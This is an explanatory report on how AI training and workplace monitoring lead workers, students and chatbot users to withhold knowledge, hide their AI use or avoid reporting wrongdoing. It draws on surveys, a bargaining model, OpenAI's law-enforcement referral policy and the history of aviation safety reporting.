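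The September 2025 version, by Cullen and colleagues, adds detail about ordinary jobs from an experiment in which 1,039 US workers watched similar videos. More than 80% said they had expertise that their employer had not written down, in areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects. About 60% had useful work information in private messages or in their personal AI prompts. Many workers therefore had information they could withhold, but few knew that it might be valuable for AI. Before the videos, only 9.5% correctly answered all three questions about the role of human data in building AI models.

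Cullen and colleagues then asked how willing the workers were to record a demonstration of their skills, document their work in detail, accept more monitoring, or hand over work information from private messages and AI prompts. The informed group scored 35% higher than the control group on an index of unwillingness. A rise from 20 unwilling answers in every 100 to 27, for example, would be a 35% increase. The informed workers were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored channels, but the difference (19% on a second index) was not statistically significant.

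All of these answers concern what workers say they would do, and someone who says they would refuse to document their work may still document it when their manager asks. The same version also asked participants whether researchers could use that day's answers to train AI. The informed group was only about 3% less willing, a marginally significant difference. This is much smaller than the 16-percentage-point gap in the later version, perhaps because the $10 bonus made people think about what their data were worth.

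Competition may limit how much workers can demand. Cullen and colleagues asked participants how much they would want to be paid for a 100-minute survey designed to train an AI. The informed group asked for $13 (25%) more than the control group, though this difference could be due to chance. When people were reminded that the researchers could use someone else's data instead, the gap fell to $4.

### How withholding can hurt the firm

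Cullen and colleagues explain withholding with a model of a firm and its workers over two periods. In the first period, each worker decides how much knowledge to put into recorded work, and the firm trains an AI on the records. In the second, the firm and each worker bargain over a new wage, and the firm can fall back on the AI if they don't agree. The worker's second wage is

s × max(q − a, 0)

where q is what the worker can produce, a is what the AI can produce in the worker's place, and s is the worker's share of the gain from reaching an agreement. Any knowledge that improves the AI raises a and lowers the wage. A worker therefore holds back when the loss of future pay is greater than the trouble of hiding what they know.

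Suppose a worker can produce 10 units a year, and an AI trained on her first-year records can produce half of what she recorded. Her second-year wage is half the difference between her output and the AI's. If she records everything, the AI can produce 5 and her wage is 2.5. If she leaves 4 units out of her records, the AI can produce only 3 and her wage is 3.5. Holding back gains her 1, so it is worthwhile if the effort is equivalent to losing 0.5.

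| Situation | First-year output | First wage | Second wage | Worker's total | Firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| AI, and the worker doesn't know about it | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| AI, and the worker holds back | 6 | 4.75 | 3.5 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

In the last row, the model's bargaining rule gives a first wage of 4.75, and the worker's total includes the 0.5 she loses by hiding knowledge. The firm profits from the AI while the worker is unaware of it. Once she understands the arrangement, both do worse than they would have without the AI. The firm would then gain by promising not to train on her records, if she believed the promise.

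The firm doesn't always lose. In the example, the AI never produces more than the worker, so its only benefit to the firm is a stronger bargaining position. If an AI instead brought weaker workers up to the level of the best worker, it could raise output by more than withholding lowers it.

Withholding can also spread among workers with similar knowledge. A worker gains little by hiding what she knows if her colleagues have already shared most of it. But if they have all held back, her records could be what makes the AI useful, so she has a stronger reason to hold back too. A rumour that persuades a few experienced people to stop documenting their methods might therefore lead many more to stop.

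The model assumes that the firm can't tell how much each worker knows, so the first wage doesn't depend on how much she contributes. This leaves out a pressure that matters at a monitored workplace, where a handler whose employer scores her work could lose a bonus, or her job, by holding back. The score gives her a reason to show her skill, even though the prospect of training a replacement makes her want to hide it. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how soon she expects the replacement.

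### Who should own the records

About 70% of the informed workers favoured a right to refuse or sell the use of their own records for AI training, making it more popular than collective ownership or a ban on using work data to train AI. They supported the present arrangement, in which employers generally own such records, less than the control group did. The share who strongly disagreed that paying wages gives an employer this right rose from 5.8% to about 11%. But most workers would not have accepted a pay cut to get a policy they liked.

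In the model, individual ownership gives the firm complete records but does not protect workers' wages, because each worker's decision to sell lowers the other's wage. If two workers can each produce 10 and have the same knowledge, the firm can train an equally good AI on either one's records. If the first refuses to sell, the firm can still use the second's records to train an AI that produces 5. The first worker's wage is then half of 10 − 5, or 2.5, the same as if she had no right to refuse. Since hiding her knowledge would no longer raise her wage, she shares all of it.

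Collective ownership removes this effect because the two workers negotiate together. If they refuse, the firm has no records and no AI, and each worker earns 5, as before the AI existed. If they agree, they get a share of any increase in output from the AI. Cullen and colleagues prove that workers with collective ownership share their full knowledge, and that both the workers and the firm are better off than without AI.

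The model doesn't account for disagreements within the group, although an expert whose knowledge nobody else has might do better by negotiating alone. Records of work also rarely belong to the worker alone. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) uses the term "expertise capture" for the process by which workers' knowledge and judgement become part of AI resources that an organisation controls. It points out that these resources also contain the organisation's data and information it owes to clients. The handler's messages about the garage, for instance, include details of policyholders' claims, which she and her colleagues would have no right to sell.

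Some workers have already bargained collectively over this issue. Cullen and colleagues note that in 2023 the American actors' union secured a contract that stops studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. Such a contract can restrict how recordings are used without settling who owns them.

### Resistance at Meta

These questions applied to a large workforce under Meta's Model Capability Initiative, the suspended programme that recorded US employees' computer use to train AI. If employees believed Meta's assurance that it would not use the data to judge their performance, they had no score to improve, and the only consequence to consider was the effect on the next model. In June 2026, before the suspension, Meta added controls for pausing the recording.

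Many employees objected to the programme strongly enough to sign a petition against it, but the petition doesn't show why. Some may have feared being replaced, while others may have worried about privacy or thought the data might affect their careers. The internal data exposure that led to the suspension suggests that the privacy worry was reasonable. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* observes that people have mostly discussed the programme as surveillance, although it also raises the question of who keeps an employee's expertise after they leave.

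The petition also doesn't measure how much the data was corrupted. Employees who signed it may have kept working as before, while others who didn't sign may have moved their private conversations to their phones. Pausing the recording could also have changed the data. If people paused it during sensitive or unusually skilled work, a model would have learned mostly from routine tasks.

Meta could have measured such changes by comparing its US staff, whom the programme covered, with similar employees in other countries. If use of internal documents and chat had fallen more sharply in the United States after the announcement, that would have suggested withholding. Meta would still have needed to check whether people had stopped sharing what they knew or had only stopped chatting.

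## What people hide in surveys and chatbot conversations

Meta could also have asked its employees whether they were holding back, but people who hide things from an employer may hide them from the employer's survey too. Survey researchers call part of this problem social desirability bias. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a systematic gap between what is true of a person and the answer they give when they expect others to judge it against a social norm. People may fear disapproval or material harm, such as losing a job. They may also want to keep a good opinion of themselves, and a promise of anonymity doesn't remove that motive.

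Self-censorship means withholding what one thinks or knows because of the possible consequences of expressing it. A respondent can self-censor without saying anything false, by skipping a question or choosing "don't know".

### Telling concealment from a change of mind

The best way to check whether people answer surveys honestly is to compare their answers with records of what they did. Bursztyn and colleagues collected studies that did this. People often denied disreputable things they had done but rarely claimed to have done ones they hadn't, whereas carelessness or bad memory alone should cause errors in both directions. In a study of businesses in Uganda, 85% of those that evaded tax denied it.

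Denial can also make it look as though behaviour has changed. If nobody confesses falsely, the share of people who admit to something is

t × (1 − d)

where t is the share who did it and d is the share of those people who deny it. Suppose 40% of the insurer's handlers have covered up a mistake. If a quarter of them deny it, the staff survey shows 30%. If half of them deny it the following year, the survey shows 20%, and management may congratulate itself on a more open culture.

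Opinions leave no such record, so researchers vary who will see the answers. The insurer could ask its handlers whether the AI system scores messages fairly, and randomly assign them to answer by name or anonymously. Suppose 70% of the named group and 45% of the anonymous group call it fair. Random assignment makes the groups' opinions similar, so apart from chance, the 25-point gap comes from the loss of anonymity. If the named figure rises to 80% a year later and the anonymous figure stays at 45%, the handlers are hiding more. If both rise by 10 points, opinion has probably improved.

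This works only if the handlers believe the anonymous survey is anonymous. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that postcode, gender and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of Americans. In a department of 40 people, a handler's age and length of service might be enough to identify them.

### Students who say they don't use AI

Some people hide their use of AI. Ling, Kale and Imas, in *Underreporting of AI use*, surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Imas gives more detail in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025). The most common answer students gave for their own use was one day a week or less, while their median estimate for other students was four to five days. Since they all belonged to the same student body, the two sets of answers should roughly agree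 if students report their own use honestly and estimate their peers' use accurately.

Students may overestimate how much their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report points out that they also tend to overestimate how much their peers drink, and that ChatGPT is easy to notice on other people's laptops. The researchers therefore asked another 98 undergraduates why students reported less AI use for themselves than for their peers. According to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use*, they mostly mentioned shame and the fear of looking incompetent. But these students were guessing at other people's motives. Imas believes the true share of students using AI is close to 90%, but acknowledges that nobody checked what students did on their computers.

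Suppose no student falsely claimed to use AI. If 90% of the students actually used it, a third of the users denied it, and if 75% used it, a fifth of the users denied it.

Besides shame, fear of penalties can lead people to hide their AI use. Adnin and colleagues (2025) studied how students hide their use of generative AI and how teachers respond, including by giving lower grades. The bias could also go the other way, as Imas expects that employees whose firm encourages AI may claim to use it more than they do.

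In spring 2026, 84% of students surveyed at another, unnamed university said they used generative AI at least once a week, according to *Research paper* (2026), a blog post about the results. The figure may be higher because more students use AI, because fewer are ashamed of it, or because the universities differ.

### Workers who follow AI advice less when somebody can see it

Workers often can't deny using AI, because the software logs it, but they can use it less. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork to categorize images for $10. For each image, they chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation, and could then switch to it. A human resources specialist would review their results to help decide which 30% to invite back at double the pay.

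Almog randomly varied what the specialist would see. In the private condition, the specialist would see only the share of each worker's final answers that were correct. In the public condition, the specialist would also see how often each worker had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. Almog told everyone that the specialist would favour whoever seemed likely to be most accurate at the same task, again with AI help.

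| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees use of AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers in the public condition thus became less accurate, even though being rehired depended on accuracy. They spent about two seconds longer on their own first answers, but those answers were no better, and they didn't get better at choosing when to follow the AI. In a third condition, Almog told workers that the specialist had heard about their strong track records, but this made no difference.

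The workers seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves. Afterwards, they could choose whether public feedback on their profile emphasised their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also show how much they had used the AI.

The workers had some reason to worry. Almog rehired some of them to rate others, and their pay depended on picking an accurate partner. On average, these raters marked a person down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one more answer wrong.

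These workers strategically relied on AI less, and the log recorded this correctly, so none of them lied about using it. The evaluator was also a person, and workers might care less about looking unsure of themselves to an AI system.

### Effects on records of AI use

Images that freelancers sort in jobs like Almog's often become training data. The public condition produced 27 more wrong labels per 1,000 images than the private one, and a model trained on those labels would learn from the mistakes. A developer might also treat every recommendation that a worker rejects as a sign that the AI was wrong. The developer would then count the 43 missing switches per 1,000 images against the AI, even though the workers would have been more accurate if they had followed its advice more often.

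Concealed AI use causes a different problem for developers who want text by human writers, for example to avoid model collapse. Suppose a developer collects essays only from students who say they don't use AI, which was 40% of students in the Chicago survey. If 90% of students really use AI, three-quarters of this group are users. Not every essay they write will involve AI, but the developer can't find out which ones do by asking.

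Like the insurer's falling count of messages about payment errors, a drop in reported AI use after a university bans it doesn't show how much students' behaviour has changed. The drop could even come entirely from honest students who stopped using AI, which would give an advantage to those who hide their use.

### Private subjects in chatbot conversations

Chatbot conversations can reveal sensitive personal information as well as the fact that someone used AI. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States in 2025 for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, ranking them above emails but below phone calls. Yet 47% said they had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% said they had discussed their personal finances, and 27% said they had used it for mental health support.

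They did this even though they were not confident that the company would keep the conversations private. When asked whether their chats would stay private, they answered 40 on average, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

These figures conflict less than they seem to. At least 29% of respondents both called chatbot conversations sensitive and discussed health (82 + 47 − 100), but they may have thought the advice was worth the risk. The survey asked which subjects people discussed but not what they left out, so a man who asks ChatGPT about his blood pressure without mentioning how much he drinks counts as someone who discusses his health. The sample also excluded people who avoid ChatGPT, perhaps for privacy reasons.

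The survey may itself contain some social desirability bias. Only 6% of respondents said they had discussed sexual or erotic subjects with ChatGPT. Tran and colleagues observe that respondents reported much less sexual role-play than studies of actual chatbot conversations have found, and suggest that people may not behave as they say they do.

Each respondent also rated the appropriateness of 30 imagined cases in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The ratings did not detectably depend on whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurance company or a government agency, or on the purpose, which was sometimes to train future AI models. Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details did raise the ratings, but a typical case with all three still scored only about 41 out of 100, compared with about 34 without them. These cases were hypothetical, and people who dislike an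 arrangement may still use a service that depends on it.

### Secrets that people tell only to a chatbot

Other evidence suggests that people can be more open with a chatbot than with someone they know. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026, 32% of AI users said they had told an AI something they had kept from people such as a close friend, a parent or a doctor. Among parents who used AI, the figure was 43%. DuckDuckGo markets itself as protecting privacy and offers a private AI chat service, so it benefits from publicity about how much people reveal to its competitors.

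This fits the coin-toss experiment in Zurich, in which people lied more to a machine, apparently because they cared less about making a good impression on it. The same indifference could make people more willing to confess something embarrassing. It reduces the fear of disapproval, but not the fear that the police or an employer might read the conversation later.

Many people don't know that others might read what they tell a chatbot. In a DuckDuckGo survey, only 25% of respondents knew that courts or law enforcement can demand AI chats, and 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. The survey therefore can't show how openly people would write if they knew these things.

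### What OpenAI scans and reports to the police

*Helping people when they need it most*, which OpenAI published in August 2025, describes how the company handles conversations about harm. When its systems detect a user planning to harm others, they pass the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to somebody else, OpenAI may contact the police. The company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

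The announcement angered many people online, as Al-Sibai reported in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes for work. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free-speech group, replied that such monitoring was a predictable result of blaming OpenAI for what unwell users did.

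By February 2026, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to treat the risk as imminent. The company had banned the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but had not reported it because reviewers saw no credible and imminent plan. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that month that OpenAI would report the same account under its new rules.

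OpenAI uses automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, to analyse what users write and do, and trained staff then assess flagged conversations in context (*Our commitment to community safety*, April 2026). In May, the company began offering an optional feature that can alert a person the user has chosen (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to its October announcement. The company gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February (OpenAI, *An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026), so the quarter's total is roughly one referral for every 4.5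 million weekly users. The total doesn't include conversations that reviewers read and dismissed.

Governments can also ask AI companies for users' conversations. OpenAI received 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025 and handed over data in response to 62. In the first half of 2026 it received 146, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

Users may judge the risk more by cases in the news than by these numbers. A Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI alerted the FBI. Park (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24 that he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. In October, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) described a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Anthropic's chatbot Claude about violent ideas.

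A referral can save a life whether or not other users become more guarded. But the looser criteria also give people with no violent plans more reason to hold back, because reviewers no longer need a target, a weapon or a date. A novelist might worry about this, or someone who is frightened by their own thoughts and wants help. OpenAI says it improves its detection methods partly in response to how people use its products. If cautious people stop mentioning violence, the company will have to learn mainly from those who don't know about the scanning or don't care. This could happen without anyone lying, but it is a prediction based on people's incentives, not a measured effect.

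### Does awareness of monitoring change what people write?

Researchers call it a "chilling effect" when people give up lawful activities because they fear the consequences. The best-known attempts to measure this effect concern government surveillance. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents about the mass collection of internet data, leaked by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor. The leaks gave researchers a date when many people suddenly learned that someone might be watching.

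Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries and had people rate how sensitive each term was. They found that after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about US surveillance, users searched less for terms they might expect to get them into trouble with the US government. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Traffic fell immediately after the leaks, and its earlier upward trend turned into a decline.

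Both studies observed behaviour, so they avoid the problem of people saying they care about privacy but acting as if they don't. But neither was a randomised experiment, so other events could also have affected the results. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had drawn attention to terrorism less than two months before the leaks, so some of the later decline may have been interest returning to normal. Penney compared the terrorism articles with articles on other subjects, which helps to rule out a general fall in Wikipedia's traffic but not a loss of interest in terrorism. Google's public search data also show a term's relative popularity, not the number of searches, and some people may have looked up the same things through a more private service.

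Even if surveillance caused the whole decline, the results may not carry over to chatbots. People may have more reason to keep confiding in a chatbot than to read a Wikipedia article, because the chatbot can offer advice or comfort that they can't easily get elsewhere. But a long conversation also reveals much more about them than a page view does, so they may have more reason to hold back.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes a study that observed ten computer science students using an imitation of ChatGPT. In the first session, the students concentrated on their tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, whenever they tried to send details such as names or addresses, a panel offered to remove each detail, make it vaguer or replace it with a fake one. The students protected more of the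 information with the panel than without it.

The study was small, and the panel always appeared in the second session, so practice may account for some of the change. The students were also handling details that the researchers had invented, and the panel warned them about sensitive information, not about anyone reading their messages. Still, the study suggests that people are ordinarily open with chatbots partly because they aren't thinking about privacy at the time.

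What people hide also affects how useful the data is. A question asked under a fake name is usually otherwise intact, and a model can learn as much from it as if the name were real. But if a man asks about his blood pressure and leaves out his drinking, he may get worse advice, and the conversation will look complete to whoever trains the next model on it.

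## Reports of wrongdoing and mistakes under monitoring

When an employee keeps quiet about a fraud or a dangerous mistake, other people may suffer, whereas a man who hides his drinking from a chatbot mostly harms himself. The organisation may also have no other record of what happened. Whistleblowing means reporting other people's wrongdoing, usually in one's own organisation. An error report describes a mistake, often the reporter's own.

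These reports are rare but important to an AI system. A company may record thousands of routine messages for each one that mentions a serious problem, so a model has few examples to learn from. Monitoring can't replace a report if the problem leaves no trace in the data the system reads. At the insurer, for instance, the garage's invoices may look correct even though a customer has told the handler that the garage never did the repairs.

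Reporting everyday misconduct is fairly common. *Who Gets Stitches* (Sommerfeldt, 2021) cites a US survey in which 47% of workers had seen misconduct at work during the previous year, and 32% said they had reported a colleague. If everyone who reported a colleague had also seen misconduct that year, about a third of the witnesses kept quiet. The real share of silent witnesses may be higher because of social desirability bias.

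### Fear of retaliation

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, dating from 1978 to 2020 and spanning 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation (the range reflects missing information), and four of the 30 received death threats. Fear of retaliation discouraged people in more than 40% of the cases. At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, so many of them went ahead despite the consequences they expected.

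Continuous wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. A model trained on an organisation's records from those years would have learned to treat the wrongdoing as normal.

All 30 people eventually reported wrongdoing, so the sample leaves out anyone who stayed silent out of fear. Beri and Baker partly made up for this by looking at colleagues who knew about the wrongdoing and said nothing. They also warn that famous cases may not be typical.

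Other research suggests that fear matters less. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a survey by Dungan, Young and Waytz in which people's concern for their job was largely unconnected to whether they spoke up. The only organisational factors that seemed to matter were how fair people thought their organisation was and how well it taught them about their rights and ways to report. This may be compatible with the research that gives fear a larger role, because someone who thinks an employer is fair has less reason to expect retaliation. If so, an AI system that staff consider unfair could discourage reports even if nobody has lost a job for making one.

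### Anonymity and trust in the channel

Beri and Baker found that only 13% of the whistleblowers in their sample sought anonymity, but they attribute this largely to their choice of well-known cases, since a named person makes a better news story. They recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips.

Anonymous reporting can also make a whistleblower's co-workers less willing to cooperate with one another. In Sommerfeldt's main experiment, participants imagined installing a sprinkler system with three co-workers, one of whom lost their place in the group after another reported them for misconduct. When participants knew who had made the report, they were less willing to cooperate with that person, and a $300 reward for the whistleblower made them less willing still. When they didn't know, they became less willing to cooperate with everyone. If the same happens in real teams,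 a confidential hotline could make people more guarded in their everyday messages.

More reports do not always expose more wrongdoing. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) found in a laboratory experiment that protecting whistleblowers increased reporting, but did not improve the detection or deterrence of misbehaviour as its theory had predicted. An obvious explanation is that protection also attracts unfounded claims, though the paper found that these and less informative reports did not account for the whole result. To see how unfounded claims can reduce detection, suppose a company receives 10 reports, 8 of them true, and protection raises this to 30 reports, 12 of them true. If the company can investigate only 10 and picks them at random, it will confirm about 4 cases instead of 8.

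A reporting channel also has to work. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) cites Soltes's field study of almost 250 firms, in which 20% of attempts to report misconduct met at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or a bounced email. People who give up on such a channel may go elsewhere. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers first went to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% had done so by their last report. A regulator or a newspaper may then know about a problem that doesn't appear in the organisation's own data.

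### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, began asking pilots for voluntary reports of near misses in 1959. By the time of its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the FAA had information that many people weren't reporting near misses because they feared punishment for breaking a rule. Those who did report them sometimes left out the useful details. The agency therefore couldn't tell how often near misses happened or why.

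For 1968, the FAA promised not to punish anyone involved in a reported near miss. The agency called the policy successful in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) and extended it, but gave no figures for comparison. According to an official chronology quoted in Brown's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the FAA ended the policy in 1971 because later reports had only confirmed the first year's findings.

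The same chronology shows how reports can mislead even when people have immunity. Most of the hazardous near misses reported in 1968 happened in congested airspace near large airports with air traffic control. But most of that year's 38 collisions happened in uncongested airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. Pilots in uncongested airspace may not have noticed their near misses, or collisions may have had different causes from near misses. Either way, a model trained only on the near-miss reports would have predicted collisions in the wrong places.

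In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

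The FAA started a broader reporting programme in 1975, again with immunity. Most aviation organisations opposed it. They distrusted the FAA, partly because they believed it had manipulated or left out data from the earlier near-miss study (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). The FAA then asked NASA to act as a go-between, since NASA had no power to punish pilots. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

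A NASA analyst read each report and could phone the reporter for details. The analyst then removed anything that could identify the reporter before entering the report in a database. The designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year, but received more than 5,000. Of the first 16,000, over 11,000 involved human error, which people have good reason to hide.

Both the FAA's and NASA's programmes offered immunity, so the difference in response suggests that people also cared about who would read their reports. But the difference may also be partly due to pilots' and controllers' organisations, which recommended NASA's system to their members after the FAA agreed to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the database.

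In 1979, Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to abolish the immunity. He objected that people who had endangered lives could escape punishment by filing a form, even if others had seen the violation. In 1976 and 1977, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while immunity blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond added that the FAA had already learned of most of the reported problems from its own sources, which were more current and easier to verify.

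Supporters of the system replied that only about 3% of reports involved enforcement. They feared that without immunity, people would also stop reporting incidents when they weren't sure whether they had broken a rule. Congressman John Burton found that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't ask NASA about them within the 45-day limit.

The two sides compromised. The FAA still could not use the reports as evidence, but immunity now covered only the person who filed a report, instead of everyone involved. That person had to file within 10 days and have no earlier violation on record. The FAA could also record a new violation if it imposed no penalty. A pilot could therefore reduce the risk of punishment by reporting a mistake, whereas the insurer's handler was called to a meeting for writing frankly.

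NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It's unclear how much of this growth is due to the protection, because air traffic has grown too, and cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators also send reports. The protection is also limited, because NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, and NASA says it keeps the most "engaging, pertinent" ones there. A model trained on the database would therefore learn from NASA's selection of what people chose to report.

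NASA adds that American health care, firefighting and construction have since developed reporting systems of their own.

### Evidence on AI and willingness to report

Some researchers have studied whether people will report wrongdoing to an AI. In Gao's experiment in *Technology Advancements for Whistleblowing Reporting Platforms*, participants were more willing to report by phone when a live agent handled the reports, because they felt more supported. They were more willing to report online when a virtual agent did, because they thought it was more efficient and gave them more control. They didn't consider the online platform significantly more anonymous than the phone.

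In Case IQ's *AI and Whistleblowing Through the Employee Lens*, a software vendor's survey, US employees said they would be more comfortable reporting a violation to a chatbot than directly to human resources (HR), but some worried that someone could trace the report to them. A chatbot might stop feeling safer once people wonder who keeps the transcript. The preference for a chatbot may also reflect how employees see HR more than how they see chatbots.

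People have mixed reactions to chatbots in settings that don't involve reporting an employer. Survivors of domestic abuse interviewed for *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse* thought a chatbot would offer more anonymity and less judgment than a person. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, an experiment on medical advice, initially found no significant difference in openness between people talking to a chatbot, to a human through a computer and to a human face to face.

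Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, studied whether people will report misconduct that involves an AI. Participants instructed either a human or an AI agent to report die rolls, and told the agent how strongly to put profit ahead of accuracy. Inflated reports could take money from a charity. The study had 600 human participants and used three language models as agents, and it found that delegating to AI harmed the charity more than delegating to people.

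The researchers then showed instructions to 300 observers, who could flag an instruction at a personal cost. Flagging cancelled the gain of the person who gave the instruction and benefited the charity instead. Observers flagged more often when the instruction was more unethical, but whether it was addressed to a human or an AI made no difference. Because people gave AI agents more unethical instructions, observers flagged more of those instructions overall, which fully offset the additional harm from using AI.

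The experiment suggests that people will hold someone responsible for misconduct even if a machine carries it out. It provides little evidence about how monitoring affects whistleblowers, because the observers were not under AI surveillance themselves. They also knew what they would lose by flagging, while an employee has to guess how a manager or colleagues will react.

There is little direct evidence that AI monitoring deters people from reporting wrongdoing. Blanche argues in *Watching the Watchers* that systems that analyse workplace communication may discourage dissent, grievances and whistleblowing by flagging them as anomalies. This is plausible, since flagging a message casts suspicion on its author, but Blanche does not measure the effect. In the theme-park experiments, students complained more under AI surveillance, though they had little to lose.

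The handler might also take her suspicion to the compliance department in person. The company would then find out about the garage, and only the message data would be incomplete. A fall in frank messages therefore does not by itself show that people have stopped reporting. The company would also have to count reports made in other ways.

### When serious incidents disappear from the data

A fall in the number of reports can be mistaken for an improvement in safety. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how the FAA made this mistake after 1981, when three-quarters of US air traffic controllers lost their jobs following a strike. The agency repeatedly cited a decline in reported near misses as evidence that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group then obtained the original reports from local offices and found that many had never reached the FAA's database. Near misses had been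 rising all along, and the agency raised its figure for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its figure for 1984 from 299 to 589.

In that case pilots had sent the reports, but the agency had failed to record them. The consumer group could find the error because the paperwork still existed. If the pilots had not reported the incidents, there would have been no paperwork to find. The US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) wrote in *Near Mid-Air Collisions* (1989) that "only those incidents reported are known".

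The damage is harder to detect when people withhold some kinds of reports more than others. Suppose the insurer has 60 minor incidents a year, such as letters sent to the wrong address, and 40 serious ones, such as large payments for repairs that nobody did. Staff report half of each. After the company installs its monitoring system, staff become afraid to put serious matters in writing. They still report half of the minor incidents but only a fifth of the serious ones.

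| | Minor | Serious | Serious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen each year | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Reports before monitoring | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Reports after monitoring | 30 | 8 | 21% |

Before monitoring, the reports miss half of the incidents but include the right proportion of serious ones, so a model trained on them would correctly learn that 40% of incidents are serious. A model trained on reports made after monitoring begins would learn that serious incidents have become about half as common, although only the reporting has changed.

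Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning the chance of a record being missing depends on what it would have contained. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. A company ten times as large would receive 300 minor reports and 80 serious ones, and the serious share would still be 21%.

The ratio of serious to minor reports depends on both the incidents and people's willingness to report them:

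reported ratio = true ratio × (share of serious incidents reported ÷ share of minor incidents reported)

After monitoring begins, staff report 20% of the 40 serious incidents and 50% of the 60 others, so the company receives 8 serious reports and 30 others. It would receive the same reports if serious incidents had fallen from 40 to 16 and staff still reported half of everything. The company can't tell from the reports alone which has happened. If it assumes that serious incidents have fallen and assigns fewer investigators to them, even fewer will come to light.

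### When automated detection makes up for lost reports

An employer could reply that it no longer needs people to come forward, because software can find what nobody dared to report. Aircraft, for example, carry collision-avoidance systems that warn pilots when another plane comes too close, whether or not the pilots would admit to a near miss. The US National Transportation Safety Board requires operators to report some of these warnings (Rosenkrans, 2011).

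The insurer could do something similar by checking payments against bank records and photographs of repaired cars. Suppose 20 of its 40 serious incidents are payments for repairs that never happened, and in the other 20, managers tell handlers in conversation to delay valid claims. Staff reported 10 of each before monitoring and report 4 of each afterwards. The payment check finds 18 of the fake repair payments, including the 4 that staff still report, but none of the delayed claims.

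| Serious incidents the company knows about | False repairs | Delayed claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports before monitoring | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Reports after monitoring | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Reports after monitoring, plus payment checker | 18 | 4 | 22 |

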